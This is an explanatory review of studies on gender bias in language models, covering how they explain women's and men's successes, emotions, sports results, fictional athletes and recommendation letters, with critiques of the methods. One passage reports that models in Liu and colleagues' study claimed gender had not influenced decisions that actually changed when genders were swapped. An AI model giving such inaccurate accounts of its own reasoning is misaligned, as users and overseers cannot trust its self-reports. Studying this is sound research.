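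In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) propose a statistical remedy and test it on an older type of language model. They treat the templates and trait words as random samples from all the sentences a researcher might have used. They then estimate how much results vary from template to template, and test whether the gender difference is larger than expected from that variation. They also give less weight to sentences to which the model assigns a low probability.

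Some studies use language models to write the test materials or read the answers. GPT-4o wrote the templates for Raj and colleagues, and two graduate students checked them. In Rozado's study, 13 of the tested models wrote the CVs and job descriptions, and one of them, GPT-4o mini, also read the answers to identify which candidate each model had chosen. Real CVs are messier, and women and men may describe the same experience differently, which swapping names does not reproduce. Automatic marking also introduces errors. Guey and colleagues found that their software had recorded about 5% of responses as neutral when the models had disagreed in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French. Correcting the scores did not change the direction of the results.

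Researchers can ask models tens of thousands of questions, which can make even a very small difference statistically significant. For paired ratings, the usual test statistic is the average difference, measured in standard deviations, multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. A value above about 2 counts as significant. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations gives 0.9 with 100 pairs and 9 with 10,000. In Rozado's study, models' ratings of single CVs differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, which he calls negligible, yet the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁸. No single model's difference was significant.

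Guey and colleagues avoid this problem by using effect sizes, but their sample is also less varied than its size suggests. The 720 answers about managers that they collected from each model come from only two sentences, which they translated into twelve languages and repeated 30 times in each language with slightly different instructions. More repetitions make the estimate for those two sentences more precise but add little evidence about gender and leadership in general.

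Raj and colleagues concede that nobody can say why the person in a one-line story succeeded. Attributing the success to luck is therefore not an error. Some tests avoid this problem by letting the model decline to choose. In one GenderBench probe, a boy and a girl stay behind to talk to a teacher, and the model has to say who was good at maths. The correct option is "undetermined". A test that asks the model to choose among causes could include a similar option, but if a model always chose it, the test would not show how that model explains success when a user asks for a reason.

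Pikuliak also suspects that the literature as a whole is skewed towards findings of bias, because researchers who find none may keep changing the experiment until they find some, and because studies that find none are harder to publish. GenderBench includes probes on which models do well, partly to correct for this.

### How one model can pass and fail

The twelve models in GenderBench date from early 2025 or before, and GenderBench lists no results newer than May 2025, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. They remain useful for comparing methods, because every model took every probe. In the results that GenderBench (2025) published, 0 stands for the least biased model theoretically possible and 1 for the most biased:

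| Model | Matching statements to genders | Writing characters for occupations | Wording of business letters | Average of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.842 | 0.018 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.238 | 0.624 | 0.000 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.687 | 0.571 | 0.000 | 0.133 |

The first column comes from a multiple-choice question about whether men, women or neither are more likely to say something like "I am emotional". Of the twelve models, Llama-3.1-8B scored best on this test and worst on writing characters for occupations, while the reverse was true of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Which of the two looks less stereotyped therefore depends on which test a developer runs, and the averages almost completely hide this disagreement.

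The answer format might explain part of this, since a model can choose "neither" in a quiz but has to invent a person for a profile. It can't explain all of it, because Llama-3.1-8B had the second-worst score on the probe with the boy and the girl, which is also multiple choice. Kazemi and colleagues and *Once Upon a Bias* both cite a similar mismatch reported by Lum and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and measures of bias in longer, more realistic texts such as bedtime stories.

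GenderBench gives models letter grades based on scores that each have a margin of error, and if that margin overlaps two grades, the model receives the better one. Pikuliak acknowledges that the boundaries between grades are subjective. The 14 probes cover hiring, medical questions, emotions and quarrels between couples, but none tests how a model explains success or failure, so a model could earn top grades throughout and still attribute men's wins to talent and women's to hard work.

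## Do models give different reasons for women's and men's successes and failures?

*Talent or Luck?*, by Raj and colleagues, seems to be the only published study that directly tests whether language models explain women's and men's successes and failures differently. The gaps it found between women and men are small and inconsistent. Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their results do not show this for women as a group.

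### The experiment

The 400 templates describe 20 successes and 20 failures in each of ten areas of life. In sport, someone scores or misses the winning goal of a state championship. In healthcare, someone diagnoses or misdiagnoses a rare disease, and at work, someone wins a new client with a presentation or fails to impress one. Raj and colleagues filled in names and identities to make about 140,000 prompts. Each person has a gender and also a nationality, a race or a religion, so the groups include Korean women and Sikh men. Each group has five names.

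The three main models were Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All three were available by May 2025, when the first version of the study appeared, and are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

Each model explained outcomes in three settings:

- One person succeeds or fails, and the model chooses one of the four causes.
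- Two people have the same outcome, such as both winning a competition, and the model chooses a cause for each.
- An observer offers a reason first. For example, one person wins a mathematics competition, another remarks that the winner got lucky with the questions, and the model then gives its own explanation.

In the third setting, the observer's remark changed the models' answers considerably, especially about failures. But the observer and the person observed always had the same gender, so the study cannot show whether a model's answer changes more when a man calls a woman lucky than when another woman does.

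The models differed widely in how they explained outcomes in general. Aya attributed both successes and failures mostly to task difficulty and luck, while Qwen and Llama relied most on effort. The models tended to attribute successes in sport, healthcare and the workplace to internal causes, mainly effort. Raj and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama and found that the smallest leaned towards external causes, particularly for failures. The largest leaned towards internal causes, more so for failures than for successes.

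### Women and men compared

The clearest numbers on gender come from the first version of the study, in which Raj and colleagues paired men with women and subtracted one person's *d* from the other's. They published six grids of these differences for Qwen, each with 30 comparisons between a man of one race and a woman of another who had the same outcome. A positive number means that the model attributed the man's outcome to him more than it attributed the woman's to her.

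| Area and outcome | Lowest difference | Highest difference | Average of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, success | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Economics, success | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Media, failure | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Education, failure | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Technology, failure | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Economics, failure | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Every race appears equally often among the men and the women, so the effect of race should largely cancel out in the averages. If it does, Qwen attributed both success and failure slightly more to effort and ability for men than for women. The differences are tiny. If the four probabilities add up to 1, a gap of 0.05 means, for instance, that effort and ability have a combined probability of 52.5% for the man and 50% for the woman.

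In the sport grid, even the average of 0.01 depends on the men's race. South Asian men scored 0.04 or 0.05 above women of every other race, while East Asian men scored level with the women or slightly below them.

The direction of the gap is less certain than its size. The grids are labelled "male-female", which suggests that the women's score was subtracted from the men's. But the accompanying text describes the scores for male–female pairs as "largely negative", which may be true of the other models but does not fit these six grids. If the label is reversed, women got the extra credit and the extra responsibility.

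For healthcare and the workplace, the paper has no such grids, only bar charts that show *d* separately for women and men, without printed values. The bars fit within the charts' scales, so the scales put an upper limit on the gender gaps. Aya's chart for healthcare across nationalities runs from −0.08 to 0.08 for successes and from −0.23 to 0.23 for failures, so women and men could differ by at most 0.16 after a success and 0.46 after a failure. Its charts for sport have similar scales. Llama's chart for the workplace runs from −0.22 to 0.22 for successes and from −0.13 to 0.13 for failures. Raj and colleagues report that Aya's gender gaps varied in size and direction, with women getting more internal explanations than men in some groups and fewer in others.

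### Less credit and more blame?

One of the study's findings conflicts with its headline that women get both less credit and more blame. Raj and colleagues report that Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men of the same groups, but they don't specify whether this applies to successes, failures or both. The women got more credit than the men if it applies to successes, more blame if it applies to failures, and more of each if it applies to both.

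White and Black men received mostly external explanations. In the first version of the study, Raj and colleagues took this as a sign that these men got less credit for success. In the revised version, they call the result for White men counterintuitive. It is counterintuitive only if one expects models to favour whoever has more power in society, and the study was testing that expectation.

Some results for race also don't fit the headline claim. In the paired comparisons, the models attributed White people's failures to internal causes more than the hypothesis predicts, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen gave East Asian people less personal credit for success, which fits the claim, but it also held them less responsible for failure, which does not.

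Raj and colleagues measured, separately for men and women, how much a second person's race, religion or nationality shifted the models' explanations. They see signs of gender norms in the areas of life with the largest shifts. Sport stands out for men when the second person's race or religion varies, but for women when nationality varies. The workplace stands out for men when race or nationality varies, but for women when religion varies. If traditional ideas about men's and women's work were behind the shifts, sport and the workplace should each stand out for the same gender in every comparison.

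The prompts may have signalled gender poorly, so small gaps don't prove that the models treated women and men alike. Some names are on both the men's and the women's lists: Yuki for Japanese people, Li for Chinese people, Pema for Buddhists and Amrit for Sikhs. Each list has only five names, so a fifth of the names in these groups could not indicate gender.

Pronouns are another problem. Raj and colleagues say they used names rather than pronouns in the questions, but many of their published templates contain "her", and the sample answers begin with "She". If the men's versions kept this wording, the model read about a James who misdiagnosed a disease in "her patient". It could have treated James as a woman or responded differently because the wording was odd, and either would make the comparison between women and men less reliable.

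On gender alone, these three models sometimes explained women's and men's outcomes differently. The differences were usually small where exact figures exist, and their direction changed with the model and the group. The study gives no good reason to think that the models generally attribute men's success to talent and women's to luck, although it opens with that example.

### What the word "internal" conceals

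The study could also have missed a real pattern, because *d* does not distinguish a man credited with talent from a woman credited with hard work. Research on human judges would lead us to expect this pattern, among others, in male-dominated work.

Attributing more of a woman's success to internal causes may therefore be less flattering than it sounds, because internal explanations in this study usually credited effort rather than ability. Aya used ability less than any other cause, Qwen used effort most, and Llama consistently chose effort over ability when explaining success. The higher scores for Hispanic or Middle Eastern women could come entirely from effort, in which case they would not show whether the model associated these women with talent.

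Combining the two causes also makes it hard to interpret a high *d* after a failure. Raj and colleagues treat it as blame, but in Weiner's account, failing through lack of ability brings pity rather than anger. So the study does not really measure blame. On that separate question, Sharma and colleagues found that models tend to favour women.

Raj and colleagues have released their data and full results, so other researchers should be able to separate effort from ability and compare women with men directly without running a new experiment.

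### Emotions as indirect evidence

The emotions a model describes can also suggest how it explains an outcome. According to Weiner, people feel proud of a success when they attribute it to themselves, but they can be happy about a good result whatever caused it. If a model describes a man as proud and a woman as merely happy, it may be treating the man as more responsible for the result.

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, collected this kind of evidence from GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all models from 2023. They told each model to take the role of a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion it would feel in each of 7,586 events. The events came from an international survey in which about 3,000 people described situations from their own lives. Removing answers longer than one word left about 213,000 responses.

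| Emotion | Times given to a man | Times given to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The models attributed pride to men more than twice as often as to women, and joy to women about one and a half times as often as to men. For the main emotions, the gender gaps had the same direction in all five models but varied widely in size. Mistral-7B had the smallest gaps, followed by GPT-4. The largest Llama 2 model attributed anger to men 3,270 times and to women 645 times. Still, the models often gave women and men the same emotion. When they attributed anger to a man, they also attributed it to a woman in 53% of cases.

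Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues regard the shift from anger to sadness as a loss of agency, because an angry person thinks they deserved better and wants to act, while a sad person sees themselves as helpless. This is plausible for failures, since someone who is angry about a lost match probably thinks the result could have been different. But they might be angry at the referee, a teammate or themselves, and a one-word answer does not show which.

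GPT-4 attributed both pride and shame to men about twice as often as to women. Both are feelings about oneself, so GPT-4 may have treated men as more responsible for both good and bad outcomes, which would match the usual reading of Qwen's grids. But perhaps few of the events involved achievement. The survey asked people about times when they felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues give the example of a serious argument with a loved one.

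The instructions may have made the stereotypes stronger. One version told the model to answer in strict accordance with the nature of its assigned identity, which could prompt it to act like a typical man or woman. A sports report about a woman contains no such instruction. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also compared the answers with the emotions that the women and men in the survey had actually reported. The stereotyped pattern did not match, so the answers did not simply reflect real differences.

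Results from 2025 are mixed. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gave models a nationality as well as a gender, and again they associated anger and shame with men and sadness and fear with women. But they assigned joy about equally to both genders, so the earlier gap did not reappear. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), whose models include GPT-5 mini, tests a somewhat different task, recognising people's emotions. In one set of its results, the gender differences for anger, sadness and fear were far from statistically significant when the model received no examples or special instructions. Part of the older pattern may therefore have come from asking models to play a man or a woman.

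### Achievement for him, security for her

According to the University of Mannheim press release *Hidden morals and values in language based AI models*, some models emphasise achievement when a questionnaire describes a man, and security and tradition when it describes a woman. The underlying research only partly supports this claim.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave six English-language models a standard values questionnaire. It contains 57 short portraits, such as one of a person who values creativity, and comes in "he" and "she" versions. People who take it rate how much each person described resembles them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For the models, Pellert and colleagues calculated how strongly each portrait implied each answer, then compared the results for the two versions.

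One study found some signs of gender bias, but described the differences as ones that "mostly appear small". The largest was in DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement when the portraits used "he". The study's account of its results mentions no matching emphasis on security or tradition for women. Saying that models associate men with achievement and women with security therefore makes the finding sound more general and more symmetrical than the one clear difference the study describes.

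The models were also early, mostly relatives of BERT, which analyse text and do not hold conversations. Pellert and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because the companies running such models may change the answers without documenting it.

The questionnaire measures what a person finds important, not why they succeed or fail, so even a large difference would not have shown a difference in attribution. A person can value achievement without achieving anything. At most, a model that associates men with pursuing success might be more likely to explain a man's win by ambition, but nobody has tested this on these models.

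### Newer models and explanations in their own words

No published study appears to have given the four causes to a leading model from 2026, or to have let any model explain women's and men's outcomes in its own words and then compared the reasons. Raj and colleagues name free explanations as their next step. Shi and Morstatter observe that relatively few studies, inside or outside AI research, have examined how gender shapes causal explanations. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), despite its title, is about whether models credit quotations to the right author.

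The closest recent experiment, in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026), concerns decisions. It drew on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, as the questionnaire did. In each scenario, set in a workplace, family, school or public life, two people propose decisions that serve different values, and the model has to support one. The researchers then swapped the two people's genders and counted how often the model switched sides.

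On average, the seven models switched which proposal they supported in 8.1% of cases. Qwen3-Max, which Liu and colleagues tested in May 2026, switched in 5.6% of cases, and 97% of those switches favoured whichever proposal came from the woman. Because switches were rare, Qwen3-Max supported the woman's proposal only 52.6% of the time overall. The other models, most of them smaller and older, also favoured women's proposals.

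Liu and colleagues also asked the models to give a reason for each decision and to state whether gender had influenced it. The models often answered that gender had not influenced decisions that had changed with it. In Qwen3-Max, the rate of these changes rose to 7.4% when the model only had to name its decision, so the extra questions did not cause the changes in that model.

When explaining a result in its own words, a model might write that a woman won her race because she trained hard and add, if asked, that her gender was irrelevant. To check this, a researcher would have to collect many explanations for the woman's win and many for a man's win in the same race, then count how often each set mentions training, talent, weak opponents and luck.

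## Do models treat women's and men's sporting achievements alike?

Sports journalists have tended to ask women less about the sport itself. Fu, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2016), in *Tie-breaker*, measured this in 81,906 questions and comments that journalists put to 358 tennis players after matches between 2000 and 2015. They trained a simple language model on live text commentary from equal numbers of men's and women's games. They then calculated how badly this model predicted each question, using a standard measure called perplexity. For a question of *N* words,

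perplexity = (1 ÷ the probability the model gives to the whole question)^(1/*N*)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A low perplexity means a question resembles match commentary. "What about your serve, Rafa?" scored low, and "Who designed your clothes today?" scored high.

Questions to men had a lower average perplexity, so they were more about the game. The gap remained when every player counted equally, so a few frequently interviewed stars did not cause it, and it was wider among unusual questions. Women ranked outside the top ten got fewer game-related questions than women in it, while ranking made no significant difference for men. Winning or losing made no significant difference for either gender. The transcripts don't identify who asked each question, so Fu and colleagues could not rule out that different journalists cover the men's and women's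 games.

Television news has given women's sport little time. Researchers have measured its share of coverage on Los Angeles stations and ESPN's highlights show SportsCenter every five years since 1989. Purdue University (2021) puts the share at 5% in 1989 and 5.4% in 2019. It was higher in 1999 and 2004 than in 2019, according to Sternheimer's *One and Done* (2021), while the Women's Sports Foundation's *25 Year Study Shows Coverage of Women's Sports on Televised News* (2015) gives only 3.2% for the local stations. USC's *News media keeps pressing the mute button on women's sports* (2021) reports that 80% of the programmes in the 2019 round had no women's sport, and that SportsCenter's share would have been 3.5% without the Women's World Cup. In the latest round, covering 2024, the share was 9.2%, according to Moritz's *Research roundup* (2026).

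Women's share of coverage is quite different elsewhere. Sport New Zealand's *2025 Sports Media and Gender Report* (2026) puts women's sport at 26% of that country's sports news. NBC's prime-time Olympic broadcasts last gave men's events more time than women's in 2014, according to Awful Announcing, a sports media site, and women's gymnastics has had more than twice the airtime of men's.

The tone of women's sports coverage has changed more than the amount. According to USC, broadcasters in the 1990s routinely insulted and sexualised women athletes. By 2014 their commentary was respectful but flat. Musto, Cooky and Messner (2017) call this style "gender-bland sexism" in *From Fizzle to Sizzle!*.

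Written text affects a language model more than airtime does. Cambridge University Press' *Gender Bias in Sports Language Continues* (2016) draws on a database of billions of words. According to Cambridge Network's account, sports texts mention men almost three times as often as women, compared with twice as often in English generally, and writers label the gender of women's sport much more often than that of men's sport. A model trained on such text could easily learn that an event without a label is the men's event.

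These counts don't include the reasons journalists gave for a win. Fu and colleagues found that "luck" and "lucky" came up in questions to more of the men, and "nervous" and "nerves" in questions to more of the women. The first finding is the opposite of what we would expect if journalists attributed women's wins to luck. But a question containing "lucky" may not be about why the player won, and the match records start in 2000 for men and 2007 for women, so men may have had more chances to hear any given word. In an undergraduate thesis on the Spanish newspaper *MARCA*, *Gender Stereotypes in Sports Media*, Mann (2026) found stereotypes about performance in only two of 96 articles on women athletes, and emotional or personal ones in 13. The thesis included no articles on men for comparison, so it can't show whether *MARCA* explains women's results differently.

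### Asking a model who won

Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, tested whether models assume an event is the men's when gender isn't specified. For 169 Olympic team events from 1988 to 2021 that had both a men's and a women's competition, Biester asked six models who won the medals, once for the men's event, once for the women's, and once without mentioning gender.

At the 2012 Olympics, Germany won gold in the men's coxed eights, a rowing event, with Canada taking silver and Britain bronze. In the women's race, the United States won gold, Canada silver and the Netherlands bronze. A question about "the coxed eights" in 2012 therefore has two correct answers, and a helpful reply would give both. A model can instead give only the men's results, with or without labelling them as the men's. If it omits the label, the reader has no sign that the American women won anything.

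To score replies, Biester used F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong and missing countries and ignores the order of the medals:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missing)

Two right countries and one wrong one give 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.67. Biester then calculated three bias scores, the first and third of which use F1. Each runs from −1 (favours women) to 1 (favours men):

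- The knowledge score covers questions that state the gender. It is the average F1 for men's events minus the average F1 for women's events.
- The explicit score covers replies that label the gender although the question did not. A reply with only men's medallists gets 1, one with only women's gets −1, and one with both gets 0.
- The implicit score covers replies with no label. It is the reply's F1 against the men's results minus its F1 against the women's.

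Biester illustrates the third with a reply that names Germany, Canada and Serbia. Two of these countries won medals in the men's race and one in the women's, so the score is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

| Model | Average F1 | Knowledge score | Explicit score (share of replies) | Implicit score (share of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 (69%) | 0.03 (31%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 (86%) | 0.28 (14%) |
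| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 (41%) | 0.11 (50%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 (44%) | 0.29 (53%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 (36%) | 0.16 (63%) |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 (78%) | 0.27 (21%) |

When the question stated the gender, the models answered as accurately about women's results as about men's. None of the six knowledge scores differed significantly from zero, and four leaned slightly towards women. When the question did not state the gender, every score leaned towards men, though the explicit scores of the two Llama models were not statistically significant.

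Studies have to report accuracy separately for questions that clearly specify a women's event, because an overall bias score can hide errors on them. A model that names the right champion whenever the question says "women's", but never names a women's champion otherwise, could get the same score as a model that often gives wrong answers even when the word is included.

The explicit scores are hard to turn into a rate of omission. GPT-4o's score of 0.13 means that the men-only share of labelled replies was 13 percentage points higher than the women-only share. The score would be the same if 13% of these replies were men-only and the rest gave both, or if 56.5% were men-only and 43.5% women-only.

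The implicit scores probably understate the male default. A perfect list of the men's medallists in the coxed eights would score only 0.67, because Canada won silver in both races. Errors also pull the score towards zero, since a wrong country usually matches neither race. This may be why the three most accurate models score 0.27 to 0.29 and the three least accurate score 0.03 to 0.16. The larger models may score higher because they give the men's results more accurately, not because they default to men more often. GPT-4o's score is also based on few replies, about 24 if each pair of events produced one question.

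Biester had students mark the medallists in every reply by hand, with two students checking each reply. Leaving out confused or contradictory replies did not change the main findings.

A reply with both the men's and women's results would have served users who wanted either, and it would have needed only one more sentence. The models may have given the men's result because most people who ask about an unlabelled event mean the men's. For some sports that may be a good guess, but the models couldn't check it. An unlabelled reply is the worst option because, as Biester points out, users can rephrase their question only if they can see that they got the men's result.

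The reply lists only three countries and their medals. It may be entirely accurate about the men, and it doesn't belittle anyone with faint praise or by putting a win down to luck. Most of the usual tests would miss this kind of omission. Word counts and ratings need text about a woman, and the reply has none. Swapping genders in the question would miss it too, because the models do well once the question mentions women.

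### Differences between sports

The male default was far from uniform. Averaged over all six models, Biester's scores for questions without a gender were:

| Sport | Score | Sport | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fencing | 0.43 | Basketball | 0.05 |
| Swimming | 0.36 | Handball | 0.03 |
| Rowing | 0.28 | Field hockey | 0.02 |
| Athletics | 0.14 | Indoor volleyball | −0.01 |
| Archery | 0.07 | Artistic gymnastics | −0.32 |

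The models favoured women in gymnastics about as much as they favoured men in rowing. Biester links the gymnastics result to the sport's feminine image and television coverage, and NBC's airtime fits that explanation. The fame of Simone Biles in gymnastics and Michael Phelps in swimming may also matter.

The models' score for basketball is surprisingly close to zero, given that Biester cites the names of the American professional leagues, the National Basketball Association and the *Women's* National Basketball Association, as an example of men being the default. Part of the reason may be that the United States often wins both Olympic tournaments, so the same reply fits the men's and women's results.

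The OpenAI models answered these questions in September 2024, so the numbers describe an earlier generation of models. The male default persists at least in fiction, where Kazemi and colleagues found it in scripts by eight models in 2026. That finding doesn't show whether current models still leave out women's medals, because recalling a result is a different task from inventing a character.

### Imagining an athlete

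A model may be able to recall women's Olympic basketball results and still almost never give a woman's name to a basketball player it invents. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) gave four models only a sport and asked them to name a fictional character. One of the four was GPT-4o-mini, which Biester also tested. They covered ten sports and repeated each request 100 times in Persian and 100 times in English. For basketball, football, wrestling and boxing, the share of women's names was close to zero in every model.

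In gymnastics and figure skating, by contrast, the shares of women were mostly higher. Requests in English also produced more women than requests in Persian for swimming and tennis, which are less accessible to women in Iran.

Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian, but their index is higher in English for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. The index is the average of |2*p* − 1| over the sports, where *p* is the share of women's names, so it measures distance from an even split, regardless of which gender is in the majority. If the English names were 90% women for gymnastics and 10% for boxing, both sports would score 0.8, and so would the average. If the Persian names were 50% and 5% women, the scores would be 0 and 0.9, which average to 0.45. The Persian index would be lower even though Persian had far fewer women overall. Both claims can therefore be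 true, but only if "disparity" means a shortage of women in the conclusion and a split along stereotyped lines in the index.

The Persian figures are also less certain. Persian pronouns have no gender, so Kalhor and Bahrak inferred gender from names, and their two name-checking programs disagreed on 13% of the Persian names, compared with 3% of the English ones. The request did not mention winning, so the experiment shows which gender models associate with a sport but doesn't test whether they associate that gender with being good at it.

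### A surfer or a woman?

People can also see a woman playing sport without describing her as an athlete. *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) uses about 1,750 photographs of people playing sport, selected from a set in which about 30 people had named someone in each picture. It compares names like "surfer" or "tennis player" with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". For one picture of a woman surfing, 14 people wrote "surfer" and 16 wrote "woman". For a similar picture of a man, 24 wrote "surfer" and six wrote "man".

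Across all the pictures, 46% of the names used for men mentioned the sport, compared with 35% of those used for women. The statistical model compared names only by the person's gender, so some of the gap may come from differences in which sports the men and women appeared in, or in how easy the sport was to recognise.

Harrison and colleagues then examined an image-naming model that another researcher had trained on these data. It gave sport-related names a weight of 49% for men and 37% for women, almost the same gap as in the human answers. They found no sign that the model amplified the gap, but with only 89 test pictures they could have missed a moderate increase. This early model was built to label objects and could not hold a conversation, so the result is mainly useful as a clear example of a model reproducing a human habit from its training data.

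### Explaining defeats

These studies offer little evidence on whether models explain women's and men's defeats differently. Biester asked only about medallists, Kalhor and Bahrak asked for names, and Harrison and colleagues studied labels for pictures. None of them had a model write a match report, live commentary or coaching advice that had to explain why an athlete lost. The templates by Raj and colleagues include a missed winning goal, but the exact gender gaps they published for sport are for successes. These results do not show whether models attribute women's defeats to nerves, which tennis journalists have brought up with more women than men.

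## Whom do models picture as the competent doctor, and whom as the failing one?

When a physician refers a patient to a surgeon, the physician learns how the operation went and decides where to send the next patient. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used these referrals to test whether physicians draw the same conclusions from a female surgeon's results as from a male surgeon's. The data were a 20% sample of claims from 2008 to 2012 to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

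A bad result meant the patient died within seven days. An unexpectedly good one meant that a patient in one of the riskiest 1% of cases survived and did not return to hospital within 30 days. Sarsons matched female surgeons with male surgeons in the same specialty who had performed the same or a very similar procedure. They also had similar experience, similar numbers of earlier referrals and patients with a similar risk of dying. The main analysis covers physicians who had only recently begun referring patients to the surgeon. The table gives the average change in the surgeon's quarterly referrals from that physician.

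| Result of the operation | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| The patient died | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| The patient did unexpectedly well | +0.60 | +0.35 |

Male surgeons' referrals rose slightly even after a patient died, because their working relationships with the referring physicians were new and still growing. But physicians sent these men 0.22 fewer referrals a quarter than they sent similar surgeons whose patient had lived, and they sent women 0.6 fewer. Sarsons calculates that a man would have to lose three patients before physicians treated him like a woman who had lost one.

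After a female specialist's patient died, the referring physician also became less likely to turn to other women in her specialty. The share of the physician's referrals that went to women in that specialty who had not received any from the physician before fell by 53%. The death of a male specialist's patient did not affect referrals to other men, and a woman's unexpectedly good result did not significantly increase referrals to other women.

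Unrecorded differences in patients' health seem unlikely to explain the gap between women and men. A death would be stronger evidence of poor skill if women's patients were healthier in ways the data did not record, but the difference would have to be large enough to move a patient from the lowest tenth of risk to around the 70th percentile. A death also did not predict further deaths more strongly for women than for men. The gap shrank as physicians got to know a surgeon, and Sarsons estimates that it would close after 22 successful operations in the previous year.

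Sarsons's preferred explanation is attribution bias. If physicians believe that women are worse surgeons, they will attribute a woman's unexpected failure to her ability and her unexpected success to chance. Deaux and Emswiller looked for the same pattern, but Sarsons studied professionals making real decisions. The physicians never gave reasons for their referrals, so Sarsons had to infer how they explained a surgeon's success or failure. The referrals themselves show only what the physicians expected of a surgeon.

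Women surgeons also start with fewer opportunities. In *Sex Differences in the Pattern of Patient Referrals*, Dossa, Zeltzer and colleagues (2021) studied referrals to surgeons in Ontario. The study covered nearly 40 million referrals, according to Unity Health Toronto's *Male physicians refer patients to male surgeons at disproportionate rates, study shows* (2021). Male physicians favoured male surgeons over women with similar qualifications and experience, and patients' choices did not explain this preference. In Sarsons's data, however, women physicians reacted to a patient's death about as men did, though the estimate is imprecise. A preference for men and a harsher reading of women's failures may therefore be separate problems.

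### Letters that doctors write

Letters of recommendation show how doctors praise competence. Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, analysed 312 letters for people who had won posts at an American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Letters for women averaged 227 words and letters for men 253. Typical phrases were "her teaching" for women and "his research" for men. Women's letters also contained more "doubt raisers", negative remarks that often look like praise. All of these applicants got the job, so the differences do not come from weaker, rejected candidates.

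The University of Connecticut handout *Examples of Bias in Letters of Recommendation* (2018), which lists Trix and Psenka as a source, reports that 34% of letters for women and 23% of letters for men used "grindstone" language, which presents someone as hard-working. This difference is the closest the letters come to the contrast between "she worked hard" and "he is gifted", although calling a researcher meticulous does not deny her talent.

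Later studies mostly point in the same direction. *Gender bias in reference letters for residency and academic medicine* (Khan, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies covering 12,738 letters. Of the 11 studies that compared gendered adjectives, seven found a significant difference. In six of those, letter writers used more communal words for women and more agentic words for men. Only one of the 16 studies examined whether the wording was related to applicants' success.

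But the pattern depends on the specialty. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes a study of 735 radiology applicants in which letters for women were more agentic than men's, while letters in urology and general surgery followed the traditional pattern. *Systematic review of specialist selection methods with implications for diversity* reports that letters for women in orthopaedics were longer than men's.

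In *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026) expected to find the traditional pattern in 431 letters for neurology applicants from 2021–22. Their main analysis found no significant gender difference in any category, including ability, agency and hard work. They suggest that the growing number of women in neurology and the profession's advice on fair letters may help explain this. The only clear subgroup result was that full professors used words like "gentleman" for men more than words like "lady" for women. A model trained on medical letters could therefore have learned from quite different writing habits, depending on the decade and specialty the letters came from.

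### Letters that ChatGPT writes

In October 2025, Mao and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.0 to generate thirty pairs of letters for would-be orthopaedic surgeons. These letters resemble the neurology letters more than those of the 1990s. The women's and men's letters contained similar shares of agentic and communal words and were about equally long, at 310 words for women and 305 for men. Achievement words made up 5.3% of the women's letters and 5.4% of the men's. Mao and colleagues also counted words that letter writers are advised to avoid, such as "caring", "dedicated" and "hard worker". These made up 1.17% of both the women's and the men's letters, so there is no sign that ChatGPT praised women for effort and men for something better.

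Mao and colleagues calculate that thirty pairs gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.529 standard deviations. Judging by the spread of their results, that is a little over one agentic word per letter, when a typical letter has six or seven. They would probably have missed a difference of half a word, but a reader would probably not notice it either.

The differences that Mao and colleagues did find are also weakly supported. Letters about "Alex" contained about one and a half more words such as "loyal" and "dependable" when Alex was "she" than when Alex was "he" (3.3% versus 2.8%), with a p-value of 0.003. Rana and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by their number of tests. Doing the same for the thirty or so comparisons here gives a threshold of about 0.0017, and none of the reported differences would meet it except the obvious ones in words like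 "he" and "she".

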